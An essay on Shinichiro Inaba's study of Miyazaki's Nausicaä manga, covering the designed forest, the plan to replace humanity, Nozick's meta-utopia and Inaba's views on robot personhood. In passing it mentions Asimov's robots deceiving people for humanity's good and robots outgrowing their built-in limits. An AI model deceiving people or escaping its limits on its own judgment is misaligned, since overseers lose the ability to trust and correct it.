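# Shinichiro Inaba's "Nausicaa Kaidoku": engineered people, designed futures and successors to humanity

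## The manga, the book and its two editions

*Nausicaa Kaidoku* ("Deciphering Nausicaä") is a book by the Japanese social philosopher Shinichiro Inaba about Hayao Miyazaki's manga *Nausicaä of the Valley of the Wind*. Miyazaki, better known as an animator and a founder of Studio Ghibli, drew the manga as a serial between 1982 and 1994. It is set on a poisoned earth in the far future. Its heroine gradually learns that people of the distant past designed nearly everything around her, including her own body, and that they did not do it for her sake. Inaba's book came out in 1996, and an enlarged edition followed in December 2019.

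Inaba (born 1963) is a professor in the sociology faculty of Meiji Gakuin University. He took his first degree at Hitotsubashi University and then did doctoral study in economics at the University of Tokyo, according to the author's note to Inaba (2019), *Nausicaa Kaidoku* (ナウシカ解読). The note also lists two of his other books, one on the philosophy of labour in the age of AI and one titled with the question of whether a galactic empire is necessary.

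### The story, in the order of its secrets

The manga opens a thousand years after the Seven Days of Fire, the war in which industrial civilisation destroyed itself. Much of the land now lies under the Sea of Corruption, a spreading forest of giant fungi and plants that gives off a poisonous miasma. Enormous insects live in the forest and defend it, above all the Ohmu, crawling creatures the size of buildings that can think and feel. The remaining humans live around the forest's edges in roughly medieval kingdoms, with a few aircraft and guns left over from earlier times, and fight each other for the habitable ground. Nicoll (2021) explains in *Bloom and Fade Away* that the Valley of the Wind is one of the luckier places because a constant wind keeps the miasma out. The Valley is a vassal of the kingdom of Torumekia, so it has to send soldiers when the Torumekian emperor invades the neighbouring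 Dorok lands. The princess Nausicaä leads them in place of her dying father.

She is a good fighter who hates killing. According to Toyama's summary in *Kaze no Tani no Naushika (Nausicaä of the Valley of Wind)*, she wants to solve the mystery of the forest and find the "Blue Pure Land", where people can live out of reach of the forest's poison.

Nausicaä first learns something hopeful, that the forest is cleaning the earth. *Nausicaa and the Fantasy of Hayao Miyazaki* (1998), by the critic Andrew Osmond, is the longest English account of the plot and describes how this works. The trees absorb the pollution, turn to stone, and crystallise the poison into harmless sand. In the manga, the Forest People, who have learned to live inside the Sea of Corruption, confirm this, and Nausicaä sees a vision of the restored land at its centre, with grass slopes and running water. She could stay there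 in spirit but refuses. She says that the clean land will have spread in a thousand years, and that her people can join it if they survive that long and grow "a little smarter".

Meanwhile the war has gone badly for everyone. The Doroks have bred a mould as a weapon, and it escapes and spreads over much of their own country. Thousands of Ohmu run into the mould and let it eat them. New trees sprout from their bodies, and the mould becomes part of the forest. Nausicaä, in despair, tries to die with them, but one of the Ohmu keeps her alive by taking her into its mouth. Up to this point a reader can still see the forest as a natural response to human damage, able to absorb even a man-made weapon. Nausicaä then sets out for the Dorok holy city of Shuwa to find out who had the knowledge to make the mould.

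The Doroks hold a dormant God Warrior, one of the artificial giants that the old civilisation built last and that then destroyed it. On her way, Nausicaä tries to get rid of it but wakes it instead. It takes her for its mother and becomes her companion. Naming it Ohma, which means "innocence", turns it from a childish and very dangerous animal into something that reasons, speaks and calls itself a judge. She tries to raise it, telling it that anyone who divides the world into friends and enemies will end up destroying everything.

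The reversal comes when Nausicaä strays into a sheltered garden, seemingly outside time, where an ageless keeper looks after libraries, plants and whatever else of the old world deserved saving. The keeper tells her that people made the Sea of Corruption, before the Seven Days of Fire, to clean the planet and then disappear. Nausicaä reflects that "an ecosystem with a goal" goes against all the laws of nature. The keeper then asks whether she has never wondered how humans survive the miasma with such flimsy masks. They survive because the old civilisation altered them as well. Their tolerance is only partial (Nausicaä's ten older brothers and sisters died of the poison), and the alteration also left them unable to live in a clean world. The landscape she saw in her vision is real, but her people would cough up blood from their lungs on reaching it.

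In a review for the magazine *Comic Box*, Yoko Gomi called this a turn of 180 degrees. In *The Finale of Nausicaa*, Gomi points out that it changes the meaning of much earlier parts of the story. The Ohmu, until then the noblest creatures in the story and the protectors of the land, turn out to be products of biotechnology. An old legend of a figure in blue who will lead the people to a pure land had seemed to foretell Nausicaä, but now describes someone who leads them to their deaths. The garden has also had well-meaning visitors before. About two hundred years earlier, a gifted boy wrote in a note that he wanted to save humanity, then left the garden. He became the first Dorok emperor and founded the dynasty whose weapons have just ruined the country.

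The forest is cleaning the earth for the beings in a large cache of eggs, which the old civilisation stored in the Crypt of Shuwa, a living archive that also holds its knowledge and its plan. Osmond describes the eggs as a race bank of "true" humans, from which the original humanity would be reborn, while Gomi says they contain a new race meant to purify the world and rule it. The two descriptions leave open the important question of whether the planners wanted to bring humanity back or put something better in its place.

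Nausicaä confronts the guardian of the Crypt, which appears to her first as a crowd of radiant people and then as a single beautiful spirit. It says the Crypt has the technology to restore altered bodies so that everyone alive can enter the clean world. This is hard to reconcile with the keeper's statement that her kind would go extinct, and Osmond's account does not settle whether the offer is honest. Nausicaä does not test the offer. She answers that living things change and the guardian cannot, that suffering and folly will not vanish from a purified world, and that the lives of the people outside are their own whatever anyone did to their bodies. The guardian tells her that history will remember her as a devil. On her order, Ohma breaks open the Crypt, crushes the guardian, whose true form is a huge pulsating ball of matter, and destroys the eggs. Ohma then dies. Nausicaä walks out and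 tells the waiting crowd that they must live, but not that the land they hope for would kill them.

Early readers found the ending hard to judge. Gomi wrote that she could not tell whether Nausicaä had acted rightly. The argument over the Crypt's plan, and over whether anyone has the right to make or end such a plan, starts from this scene. Osmond finds even Nausicaä's hopes unclear, because when she says that her people will go on living like migrating birds, she may mean that they will adapt to clean air after all, or only that life of some kind will continue.

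These accounts draw on different versions of the manga. Miyazaki revised the serial before it appeared in book form, redrawing whole pages in places. Gomi wrote before the retouched ending came out, while Osmond worked from the collected English volumes. The accounts still agree on every plot point that matters here: a forest made on purpose, people altered to live beside it, successors to humanity kept in storage, and a heroine who destroys the successors and keeps the secret.

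### What the film leaves out

The animated film of the same name contains almost none of this. It opened in Japan on 11 March 1984, when Miyazaki had drawn only sixteen episodes of the manga, which ended ten years later. Akimoto, writing on the film as material for peace education, notes that only the first two of the manga's seven volumes relate to it. Miyazaki had agreed to draw the manga on the understanding that nobody would adapt it, but *Animage*, the magazine that serialised it, later persuaded him to change his mind.

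To make a complete film from the unfinished manga, Miyazaki merged two of the warring peoples into one and had the Torumekians invade the Valley, which in the manga is their ally and stays in the background. In the film, the God Warrior never gets a name or a mind. It hatches too early, fires a few blasts at the oncoming Ohmu and falls apart. Nausicaä dies in front of the stampede while trying to return a wounded young Ohmu, the insects bring her back to life, and peace follows. Miyazaki later regretted the resurrection, which his producer had suggested when he was stuck on the story.

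The film's last revelation comes when Nausicaä falls through the forest floor into a cave of clean sand and water and understands that the trees are purifying the soil. That the revelations end there is what matters most for a reader of Inaba. In the film, nobody made the forest or altered the people, and there is no Crypt. The moral is that humans should leave nature alone, and their descendants will then inherit a clean earth. As Gomi remarks, the manga seemed to offer the same hope until about halfway through.

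Osmond and the scholar Shigemi Inaga differ in emphasis on how far the manga departs from the film. Osmond considers the film a fair version of the first quarter of the manga and doubts only whether it reflects the whole. Inaga argues in *Miyazaki Hayao's Epic Comic Series*, a paper first given at a conference in Honolulu in 1996, that the changes in the finished manga amount to a complete denial of the film's story. He finds in the manga a deep suspicion of ecology, and reports that Miyazaki regarded the film as a failure despite its great success in the cinema. Both descriptions are defensible. The events of the film match the opening volumes fairly closely, sometimes frame for frame, but the later volumes change what those events mean. The forest that seemed to heal the earth naturally turns out to have been built to heal it for other people, which calls for a different response.

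Miyazaki did not have the reversal in mind from the start. He denied working to any overall plan, and Gomi too thought there could not have been one. Miyazaki made the last quarter of the manga years after the film, having directed four other films in between. According to Osmond, he had by then given up the Marxist ideals of his student days, and the return of war to the former Soviet bloc had shocked him. Miyazaki called working out what his early chapters implied his "homework", and admitted that he did not understand many of the issues he was raising. So the designed forest is a late idea added to an earlier one, and some questions the plot leaves open, such as how far the planners foresaw the Ohmu, may have no answer.

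### The editions of 1996 and 2019

The serial finished in March 1994, and the seventh and last volume appeared in 1995. The Japanese review magazine *Yom* ran an interview with Miyazaki and a comparison of the manga and film in June 1994, and *Comic Box*, also Japanese, devoted a special issue to the finale in January 1995. The small publisher Madosha published Inaba's book-length study in 1996 with the subtitle *Yūtopia no rinkai*, "The Critical Point of Utopia".

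The *Book List* on the fan site Nausicaa.net gives the contents in English. The book has a prologue, six chapters, an epilogue and a closing interview with Miyazaki. The first chapter, "A tale that is growing up", covers the origins of the manga and Miyazaki's work for the screen, including the television series *Future Boy Conan* and the film *Laputa*. The second retells the story, compares the manga with its film version and sets out the problems to be discussed. The headings then become more philosophical. Chapter 3, "'Suicide' of 'Nausicaä'", has sections on what it is to guard the world and on the limit of love. Chapter 4, "Sadness that is never saved", has one part on a final temptation and another on the sadness of a pastor.

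Chapter 5 has five sections, more than any other chapter, and is named after the Blue Pure Land that Nausicaä goes looking for. It moves from "uncanny utopias" through a dialectic of utopia to "meta-utopia", a framework within which many different ideal communities can exist, rather than one ideal society for everybody. It then returns to the theme of chapter 4 and ends with politics and ethics. Chapter 6 turns to Kushana, the Torumekian princess who commands the army Nausicaä joins. She has lived for revenge on her own family and has to find another reason to go on. Judging by the titles, Inaba gave utopia more sections than any other subject, though titles are poor evidence of what he argued under them.

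Readers who don't know Japanese have had little access to Inaba's study, although the manga has been available in English since the American publisher Viz began issuing it in 1988. The *Book List* describes an English translation of the study as under way and mentions a description of the contents that Inaba wrote in November 1996. The same page also lists an art book published in November 2007, so the translation was still pending eleven years after the original came out. No English translation seems to have been published since.

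A different publisher, Keiso Shobo, issued the 481-page enlarged edition in December 2019. Inaba kept the 1996 text, under its old subtitle, as part one and added a new preface, supplementary essays and a second part called *Maruchibāsu no bimeidā*, roughly "Made Beings of the Multiverse". *Bimeidā*, apparently formed from the English words "be made", refers to deliberately created beings, which would cover the Ohmu and the God Warrior, and arguably Nausicaä. According to the publisher's summary, the enlarged book compares works of fiction that came through "the ordeal of the happy ending" with others that fell into an addiction to bad endings.

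## Does anyone have the right to design humanity's future?

### A forest with makers

According to Inaba, Miyazaki wrote the later manga to overcome two weaknesses of his film, its blatant end-of-the-world scheme and its naive ecologism. Masato Hase quotes these phrases in *Animēshon to iu shisō* ("Animation as Thought"), an essay written before *Howl's Moving Castle* opened in 2004. Hase criticizes Inaba's book but accepts this claim because Miyazaki has said the same thing. "Naive ecologism" fits the film's moral that nature will heal the earth if people leave it alone.

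Inaba also saw the Valley of the Wind as a small clan state that provides soldiers in return for self-rule and is therefore a party to the war. He rejected the idea that it was a model of green living. The critic Shunsuke Sugita recalled this reading in a lecture that the Gakushuin University journal *Shintai Hyōshō* (身体表象) printed in 2024.

The film's moral, to leave the forest alone and let nature take its course, depends on the forest being natural. Once Nausicaä learns that people made it, leaving it alone means letting somebody's plan run to completion. Burning the forest interferes with that plan and protecting it helps carry the plan out, so neither can be defended as siding with nature. Appealing to an earlier state doesn't help, since the unpolluted earth would kill everyone now alive. Nor does appealing to human nature, because the old civilisation redesigned the living and also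 stored the beings in the eggs. Any case for or against the plan has to rest on something else, such as who benefits, who agreed to it, or who had the authority to start it.

The forest still has value. In *At the shore of the Sea of Corruption* (1994), an interview from a few months after the serial ended, Miyazaki said he liked to think that even an artificial forest could work as a real one and grow more complicated than anyone imagined. Its makers could not predict what it would become. He gave the example of a camphor tree planted next to his studio, which might give someone an occasion to fall in love or might come down on the building. He thought it arrogant to suppose that anyone could know. He added, "There can't be an ecosystem with a purpose," which seems to contradict the fact that people built the forest for one. He probably meant that the builders had a purpose, but that we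 can learn little from it about what the forest has since become. If so, the forest deserves care whatever its origin, and nobody has to follow its makers' intentions.

### The case for the plan and the case against it

Nobody in the manga sets out the Crypt's plan as a formal argument, but the plot supplies the parts. Inaba may have put them together differently. The case for the plan goes roughly like this:

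1. Industrial civilisation has poisoned the earth so badly that humanity will die out unless somebody acts.
2. Only the forest can clean the earth, and it works so slowly that unaltered people could not live through the process.
3. Altered people can live through it, but they cannot live in the clean world at the end.
4. Humanity as it was would ruin the earth again, so the clean world needs better inhabitants.
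5. If a future is good enough, the people who foresee it may decide who gets to live in it.

The conclusion is that the altered humans should accept that they are a stopgap and make way for the beings in the eggs. Sugita compares the plan to someone today saying that the climate is failing, so they will make a better kind of being, and asking existing humans to die out in a few hundred years. The planners would also keep this secret, because the truth would drive people to despair.

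The guardian's offer weakens this argument. If the Crypt can restore altered bodies, altered people need not die when the air clears, and the only remaining reason to replace them is that humanity would ruin the earth again. Whether that reason holds depends on what is in the eggs. Osmond thought they hold the original humanity, but those are the kind of people who caused the disaster. Gomi thought they hold a new and improved race, in which case the plan replaces humanity instead of rescuing it.

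Nausicaä's refusal also works as an argument:

1. Living things change in ways that their makers cannot foresee.
2. Suffering and folly are part of life and would persist in a clean world.
3. People's lives are their own, whatever anyone did to their bodies before they were born.
4. The guardian cannot change, and it answers to nobody alive.

Nausicaä concludes that the plan has no claim on the people outside. Yuichi Isazawa, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the manga and chaired the discussion after Sugita's lecture, gave a stronger version of her position. He said that life is always both pure and polluted, and that trying to draw a line between the two is itself the greatest violence. Sugita finds a further reason in Nausicaä's earlier despair, which he compares with Ivan Karamazov's in Dostoevsky's novel. Ivan asks how any future harmony could make up for the suffering of children. Nausicaä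 asks the same about the insects and trees that die in human wars though they have done nothing wrong.

The two sides mainly disagree about whether foresight gives anyone authority. Nausicaä denies that the planners had enough foresight, and she also denies that foresight would have given them authority. Only the second objection would still apply to planners who could predict better. Together, the objections justify refusing the plan, but not destroying the eggs, unless the eggs were a danger or there was no other way to stop the plan.

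### Three choices at the Crypt

Nausicaä had at least three courses open to her, if the story allows the last of them at all.

| | Who decides | Who dies | What people could undo later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the plan | The planners, with one visitor's consent | The altered humans, if the keeper is right; perhaps nobody, if the guardian's offer is honest | A good deal until the air clears, and very little after that |
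| Destroy the Crypt | Nausicaä, with Ohma's help | The beings in the eggs, if the unhatched can die; perhaps the altered humans later | Nothing, since the eggs and the restoring technology are gone |
| Keep the knowledge, reject the plan | Whoever controls the Crypt | Nobody at first; later, the victims of whatever a ruler makes with it | The fate of the eggs, but not the spread of dangerous knowledge |

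By destroying the Crypt, Nausicaä ends the part of the plan that provided successors, but the forest continues to clean the land. This threatens her own people, the altered humans, who have also lost the one known technology that might have let them live on clean land. Unless their bodies adapt, her choice could lead to a clean earth with no humans of any kind.

Preserving the knowledge would be the best choice if the only concern were to keep options open. Nothing in the plot required a decision about the eggs that day. But the Dorok emperors had in effect already tried this, and the result was the mould. Good intentions hadn't helped them. Sugita recalls the emperor Namulis telling Nausicaä that his brother and predecessor, Miralupa, was a truly compassionate ruler for his first twenty years, then came to hate his people because they stayed foolish. Nausicaä would have had to trust herself,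 and everyone who came after her, to do better. She also could not simply have locked the archive up, because it had a will of its own.

So the case for destroying the Crypt depends on the judgement that no one could hold it safely for centuries. The story gives a lot of support to that judgement, but much less to destroying the medical knowledge along with the weapons. A reader who believes the guardian's offer should find Nausicaa's choice hard to defend.

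### Meta-utopia

Inaba's fifth chapter approaches the problem through utopia. The headings in the *Book List* give only the order of his steps, but the manga readily supplies material for each. It contains several uncanny utopias. The Forest People live at peace, but they have given up fire and keep away from other humans. The garden preserves the best of the old world for almost nobody, and the Blue Pure Land would kill those who long for it. In philosophy, a dialectic is usually a process in which an idea develops through its own contradictions. Sugita sees something like this in the forest. The early volumes suggest that pollution will purify itself as it spreads, much as capitalism was supposed to develop into communism, but the later volumes reject any utopia that history is bound to reach.

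The word "meta-utopia" appears in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick's defence of the minimal state. Inaba probably took the idea from there, though the contents list credits nobody. Nozick begins by observing that people differ too much for any one society to be best for all of them. He then asks the reader to imagine any world to live in, including one with inhabitants who have never existed. Every rational being in that world has the same power, and may stay or imagine another world and leave for it. If you imagine a world in which everybody serves you, the others will leave. A world is stable only when its members can imagine no other world that they would prefer and that would last if its own members were free to leave.

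Real people cannot create worlds, so Nozick looks for the nearest practical equivalent. He proposes a society containing many communities, which may be as strict or as eccentric as their members like. A central authority does little more than stop communities from attacking each other and protect each person's right to leave. Under this framework, the meta-utopia, people may try to persuade everyone else to adopt their ideal, but nobody may impose one by force. Nozick calls such imposition imperialistic utopianism. He also doubts that anyone could design the best society by theorizing alone, and would rather let people try out many communities and abandon the bad ones.

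By this standard the Crypt's plan is imperialistic utopianism carried out over a thousand years. But the manga is also a hard test for Nozick's framework, which relies on people being able to leave. The altered humans are free to walk into the clean land, but they would die there, so their designers did not need a wall to stop them. Conversely, Sugita notes that the beings in the eggs could not survive in the present poisoned world.

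Nozick came close to this difficulty in his thought experiment. He does not let the reader stipulate that a world's inhabitants want most of all to live in it, since any world would then count as stable. With real designers, the rule would have to extend to biology and forbid making people whose bodies or desires confined them to one community. That principle seems sensible but is hard to state exactly, because every upbringing closes off some ways of life. Even a first language does so slightly, though not completely, as lungs that bleed in clean air do.

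People who don't exist yet are even harder to fit into the framework. They can't leave a community or choose which one to be born into, and nobody can ask them what they want. The framework can require that the new beings have the same right to leave as everyone else once the eggs hatch, but it can't settle whether anyone should hatch them. Separate communities also need places to live, and the forest is gradually cleaning all the poisoned land, so the manga's earth could hold both kinds of human for some centuries but not permanently.

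This is awkward for Nausicaä, because a technology for restoring altered bodies would give people back the exit that the old planners took from them. If the guardian's offer was honest, a follower of Nozick would reject the plan but keep the technology.

The chapter ends with politics and ethics. According to Sugita, Inaba sees ethics as concerning the individual and politics as mediating between people in different positions, with Nausicaä torn between the two. She tells the Forest People that they live within the flow of life, while she gets involved with each single life. A meta-utopia addresses the political half of her problem by keeping hostile communities apart, but it can't help a particular creature dying in front of her.

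### Deciding for everyone, and keeping it secret

Nausicaä settles the future of humanity without asking anyone, which is close to what she holds against the planners. Her choice is partly defensible because she could not avoid deciding. Once she stood in the Crypt with Ohma at her command, walking away would have let the plan continue. She also left the survivors to run their own lives, whereas the planners had fixed other people's bodies in advance. But she removed choices that later generations, who will not know what she did, might have wanted.

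Sugita objects to the destruction of the eggs, which he sees as violently drawing lines between lives. He also objects to Nausicaä's secrecy. She judges that people could not bear to learn that the clean world will kill them. Sugita grants that this makes sense as political technique, but says that it betrays her own ethics and comes from a distrust of ordinary people that she never overcomes. He also values a line of her teacher Yupa's, that others cannot become Nausicaä but can take the same path. It is hard to see how they could without knowing what she knows. Nozick's framework also requires people to be informed, since a right to leave is of little use to those who don't know what lies outside. Nozick worried about communities that would want to keep their children ignorant of the alternatives.

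Miyazaki gave a gentler account of her silence in *At the shore of the Sea of Corruption*. He said that Nausicaä knows the truth about the forest but that it is almost impossible to explain to people in words. He was satisfied if readers could see what she had been doing and feel what she would do next. This is a fair point about how to end a story but a weak defence of Nausicaä, because the dangerous fact takes only a sentence to state. She cannot put into words how to live with that fact, but she could have admitted that too.

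In the same interview Miyazaki said he had felt from the beginning that the story would end this way. This need not contradict his statement that he did not work to a plan, since he also said his view of nature changed while he was drawing. Some people had told him such an ending would betray his readers. He answered that he had not wanted to end it that way but had to, and that hope might be no more than going through hardship with the people one cares about.

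Minoru Sasaki, who edited manga for Miyazaki's publisher while the serial was running, felt somewhat betrayed by the destruction of the Crypt. In the discussion with Sugita, he said that Miyazaki's earlier stories tended to wipe out a failed civilisation and start afresh. Miyazaki had struggled against that habit for years in the later volumes of *Nausicaä*, and the ending looked to Sasaki like a relapse.

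### Hase's criticism

Hase objects to Inaba's method. He calls *Nausicaa Kaidoku* a reasonably good book of philosophy and ethics but a strange one about entertainment, because it compares the film and the manga only by their plots, dialogue and messages. Miyazaki could draw as many still panels as he liked for the manga and put any amount of talk in them, but a film has about two hours and has to keep moving. Hase says that judging the two versions by depth of thought is therefore certain to favor the manga.

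Hase gives examples of what the test misses. Inaba dismisses the end of the film as a hackneyed story of salvation, but Hase prefers a reading by the director Akihiko Shiota, who follows the colours. Blue stands for peace and purity and red for anger, and at the end the red eyes of the stampeding Ohmu turn blue across the whole plain. Viewers learn how the forest works from an explanation, but also by falling through it with Nausicaä, from the poisonous upper layer to the clean air and water below.

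Inaba suggested that Miyazaki, unhappy with a film made through teamwork and business, worked alone on the manga for ten years to get beyond it. Hase doubts the value of a utopia that someone thinks up alone at a desk. He finds Miyazaki's real thinking about utopia in his films, which locate the good life in shared physical work, and in the studio he helped to found, which gave animators a steadier living.

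Hase also argues that when the manga reveals that people built the forest, it only makes explicit what the film had already shown. The film's forest takes in poison and produces clean soil and water like a factory, with the insects as its security system. In Hase's reading, Nausicaä behaves like an engineer. She glides by understanding the wind, and she calms the Ohmu more because she knows their biology than because she loves them.

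This last claim is the weakest part of his case. A thing can work like a machine without anyone having made it, as a heart does. The film's forest has a mechanism but no makers, so nobody in the film can ask what the makers intended or whether they had the right. The film also has no altered bodies and no successors waiting for the humans to die. Still, Inaba's subject was political and moral, so dialogue and plot were the right things to compare. Inaga, working separately, found the same suspicion of ecology in the manga, along with a stern criticism of ethnic cleansing, which bears directly on a plan to clear the earth for a better population.

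Hase is more convincing about the ranking. According to him, Inaba concludes that the manga is the better work because it has the better message. But a comic can raise a question about authority that a film leaves out without being better art, so comparing their messages cannot settle which is the better work.

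## What is owed to beings made for a purpose?

Whether or not the planners of the old civilisation had the right to act as they did, they left behind many beings, each made to do a job. These beings differ in how far they could refuse their jobs.

The altered humans were designed to live beside the forest until the air cleared and then make way for somebody else. They can reject this purpose in their minds, as Nausicaä does once she learns of it, but their lungs still need the air that suited the plan. Most never get the chance to refuse, because nobody tells them what they are for.

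Ohma's makers wanted a weapon, and perhaps also a judge. Nausicaä raises it, then sends it to its death against the Crypt. Its makers would not have chosen that target, but the work is still destruction, and it ought to trouble anyone who admires Nausicaä that she gave this work to a being she had raised.

The garden keeper exists to preserve the best of the old world and shows no wish to do anything else. It never leaves the garden, though its human visitors do. Perhaps it is content, but an outsider could hardly tell whether it is or whether it was designed to be incapable of discontent.

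The beings in the eggs were meant to inherit the clean earth. They have never been awake, so they have neither accepted nor rejected the purpose others gave them, and Nausicaä kills them because of it. If beings who have never been conscious can have a complaint, theirs is the strongest in the manga.

This comparison is not Inaba's. He may discuss such beings in the section of his fourth chapter called "Sadness of the Pastor", though the *Book List* does not identify the pastor. It could be the garden keeper, which fits the original meaning of "pastor", a herdsman. The keeper also tempts Nausicaä to stay, which would suit the preceding section on temptation. But the pastor could equally be Nausicaä, who leads people without telling them how their journey will end, or the first Dorok emperor, who set out to save his people and ended up ruling them.

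### "Made Beings of the Multiverse"

The title of the 2019 edition's second part includes *bimeidā*, which is not an ordinary Japanese word. Yuichi Hasegawa used it for the artificial people in *Maps*, his science fiction manga about an ordinary boy and his girlfriend who meet Lipmira, a woman from outer space. *Maps* ran from 1985 to 1994, ending the same year as *Nausicaä*. In 2005 Inaba published *Otaku no idenshi* ("The Genes of the Otaku"), a book about Hasegawa's science fiction. The second part is very probably about *Maps* and may rework the 2005 book, though the title alone is not enough to confirm either.

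The publisher's summary of Inaba's enlarged edition refers to the "ordeal of the happy ending", presumably because the writer has to earn such an ending. After suffering on a huge scale, the story must show how people could live well without pretending the suffering never happened. The film of *Nausicaä* seems to use the resurrection to reach a happy ending without that ordeal. An addiction to bad endings would be the opposite fault, in which a writer keeps choosing catastrophe because it seems more serious.

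Made beings are a good test of this, because killing them removes the need to live with them. Ohma dies, so the manga never has to show how Nausicaä would find a place among frightened villagers for a child that could burn down a city. The summary does not say which works fall on which side, so it is unclear whether Inaba counts this against the manga.

### Why Inaba argues from science fiction

Inaba's most direct writing on what people owe to made beings is about robots. His main text is an article on where space ethics, robot ethics and the ethics of human enhancement meet, based on two talks he gave to a Kyoto bioethics group in 2013. He discussed some of the same topics in a lecture at Kochi University of Technology on 15 May 2015.

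Inaba begins the article by asking why science is so bad at predicting the future. Scientists often describe a system with differential equations, enter its present state and solve for the path it will take. But living things and societies keep producing new factors, so the number of variables grows. A modeller could add a hidden variable that controls when the others appear, but only by knowing beforehand what they will be. Inaba calls this a rigged game, played from the position of God. It works for describing what has already happened but is useless for prediction.

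Inaba concludes that forecasters should give up calculating the path the future will take and settle for a rough map of the "space of possibilities", meaning the factors that might come to matter. He thinks science draws this map better than fiction does. Fiction can take one interesting point on the map and describe life there vividly enough for readers to feel it, and good fiction also gives a sense of the possibilities nearby. Reading a science fiction story as a forecast is therefore mostly futile. Inaba learns more from a story by asking why its world would be the way it is and checking the answer against economics and engineering.

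Writers choose their points for drama, so the worlds readers remember may not be likely. The checking helps with this, but the questions that come up still depend on the stories. This is probably why a reader of robot manga spends so much time on whether robots should look like people.

The article explains why an argument about robots might apply to the creatures in *Nausicaä*, though it does not discuss *Nausicaä* itself. Older stories about superhumans usually relied on mutation, often from radiation, and on psychic powers. According to Inaba, newer fiction follows the biologist Richard Dawkins and others in treating life as a kind of information processing. It describes organisms as robots that arose naturally and robots as artificial organisms, with no sharp break between them. If that is right, it matters little that Ohma's makers used flesh instead of metal.

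### What a robot would need to be a person

In the 2015 lecture, Inaba discussed only robots with human-level autonomy. He began by saying that nobody knew whether such machines were possible, only that no argument had ruled them out in principle. Even if they were possible in principle, engineers might be unable to build them or find them not worth building, and whether anyone should build them was a further question. He said this years before AI agents could complete long computer tasks on their own.

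Such agents are relevant to what machines can do, but Inaba was asking about persons. His article offers a practical test: a finished machine counts as roughly as intelligent and free as humans if people cannot help treating it as human. The test avoids a long argument about consciousness, but it depends heavily on how people react. Slaveholders managed to treat human beings as property, and they could presumably have done the same with robots.

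Inaba argued in the lecture that a robot of this kind would need at least a society, because it could never reach a human level without many robots and humans around it. The article adds that a being with reason and a self can develop them only among others, and would have no use for them alone. There would be too few robots of any one type to make a society, so the robot would have to live among humans and use ordinary language and gestures, which would require a roughly human size and shape. A robot with a human mind and an alien body would become what the lecture calls a "monster". Inaba therefore thought that a robot with human-level autonomy but no likeness to humans would be either very hard or seriously wrong to make.

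He applied this idea to *PLUTO*, Naoki Urasawa's reworking of a story from Osamu Tezuka's *Astro Boy*. Many of its robots are weapons or heavy machines with no practical need to look human. Even the huge fighters Brando and Hercules have second bodies for daily life that pass for human. Inaba suggests that these bodies let the robots do work that people cannot and still go home to a society that accepts them. He says he does not know whether Urasawa had this in mind. A simpler explanation is that readers care more about characters with faces.

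The doubtful step in Inaba's argument is from needing a society to needing a human shape. Ohma learns to speak and reason in a towering body, with only one person for company, and people hold long conversations with software that has no body. Inaba could answer that such software learned from people who did have bodies, much as he says of the software citizens in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. Their first generation consisted of scanned humans, and later ones grow up in surroundings made to suit them. That answer is fair, but it implies that a mind can get its human company indirectly. Ohma's case better supports his claim about needing a society, because Ohma is a monster in exactly his sense and Nausicaä cannot take it anywhere people live.

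### Whether anyone should make one

Inaba reports that quite a few roboticists, especially those who build practical machines, think that nobody should make a human-like robot even if it were possible, and that it would serve little purpose. In their view, humans are the most efficient at what humans can do, and for everything else a machine should have whatever shape the job requires. Inaba refers students to an introductory book by the engineer Shigeo Hirose for this view.

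Inaba finds this quite reasonable, and his argument about society strengthens it. Robots with human minds would have to look like humans, and useful robots mostly should not, so useful robots should not have human minds. Engineers should keep them as tools, or at most give them the intelligence of a higher animal. A robot person would be an impractical luxury, though Inaba accepts that what researchers learned from building one could be enough to justify the effort.

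The problem arises once the robot exists, because its makers are then responsible for a person. This might go well with a few prototypes, which Inaba imagines developers raising carefully, sending out into society and staying ready to help. Mass production is harder to defend. A customer who buys a person and keeps it as property owns a slave. If the manufacturer instead frees each robot on completion, it violates no one's rights but has no customer to pay for the robot.

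The best case Inaba could find for making robot persons was the exploration of other star systems, where orders from Earth would take years to arrive. Even there, he doubted that a pressing need for the work would entitle anyone to produce a person for a fixed purpose and then force it to serve. In his view, a robot person has rights that others may restrict only with proper compensation, if at all, however large the benefits.

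In the lecture he compared such a robot with human volunteers. Some people who already exist are eccentric enough to accept a mission with no return and can answer for that choice, but a robot designed for the mission has never had another life to choose. Inaba noted the paradox that people would then have to take more care over robots than over each other. He explained it by the robot's dependence on human guardians, which is like that of a child, slave, pet or farm animal. A robot could still go on the mission, but only if it volunteered.

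Programming the robot to want the job may not solve this problem. Inaba argues that built-in limits cannot be absolute, because an autonomous robot goes on learning after it leaves the factory. He discusses such limits through Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being. Asimov's robots arrive at a higher law, that they must not harm humanity as a whole, and end up deceiving people for humanity's good. Humans also find ways round their limits, as when they build aircraft because they cannot fly like birds. A maker may therefore be a robot's manufacturer, owner and manager, but is not its god. This argument answers the worry about a robot that escapes its design better than the worry about one whose design works perfectly, such as a garden keeper who never complains because he has never learned to want anything but the garden.

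### The robot as a child

Inaba sees only one way to make robot persons permissible, which is to treat them as children. He points out that people have always had children partly out of love and partly for a purpose, such as support in old age or an heir for the family business. Modern ideas of human rights let parents hope for these things and steer a child towards them, but not compel the child. Robots could have the same standing. Their owners would possess them for a limited time, on condition that they eventually go free. Inaba compares this to being a freed slave or an indentured servant, and refers to his 2005 book on Hasegawa. He was therefore already using Hasegawa to think about the rights of made beings, whatever the second part of the 2019 edition contains.

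In an appendix to the article, Inaba argues that once owners have recovered their investment, they should release any robot that wants freedom and can handle it. If both sides want to continue, they can sign an ordinary employment contract. Robots would have to demand their rights, since Inaba does not expect goodwill alone to be enough. Even then, he expects abuse worse than anything that slaves, servants and children have suffered.

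The comparison fails on the question of debt. Children do not owe their parents the cost of their upbringing, and indentured servants have at least sometimes agreed to their terms. The robot agreed to nothing, and its owner has an incentive to judge that the investment is not yet paid off. Inaba's defence is that without some return nobody would pay for robots or accept liability for them. That explains why owners would want the arrangement, but it does not show that the robot owes them anything, and it is just as good a reason not to make the robot. The appendix is more lenient than the main article, which doubts that anyone may create a person for a set job and hold it to that job.

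Still, the standard is useful for judging what happens in *Nausicaä*, though Inaba does not use it that way in the article. Ohma has something like a parent but never comes of age. The keeper is a servant whose term never ends. Whoever woke the beings in the eggs would owe them an upbringing and then their freedom. That would include the freedom to spoil the clean earth, which the planners wanted to prevent.

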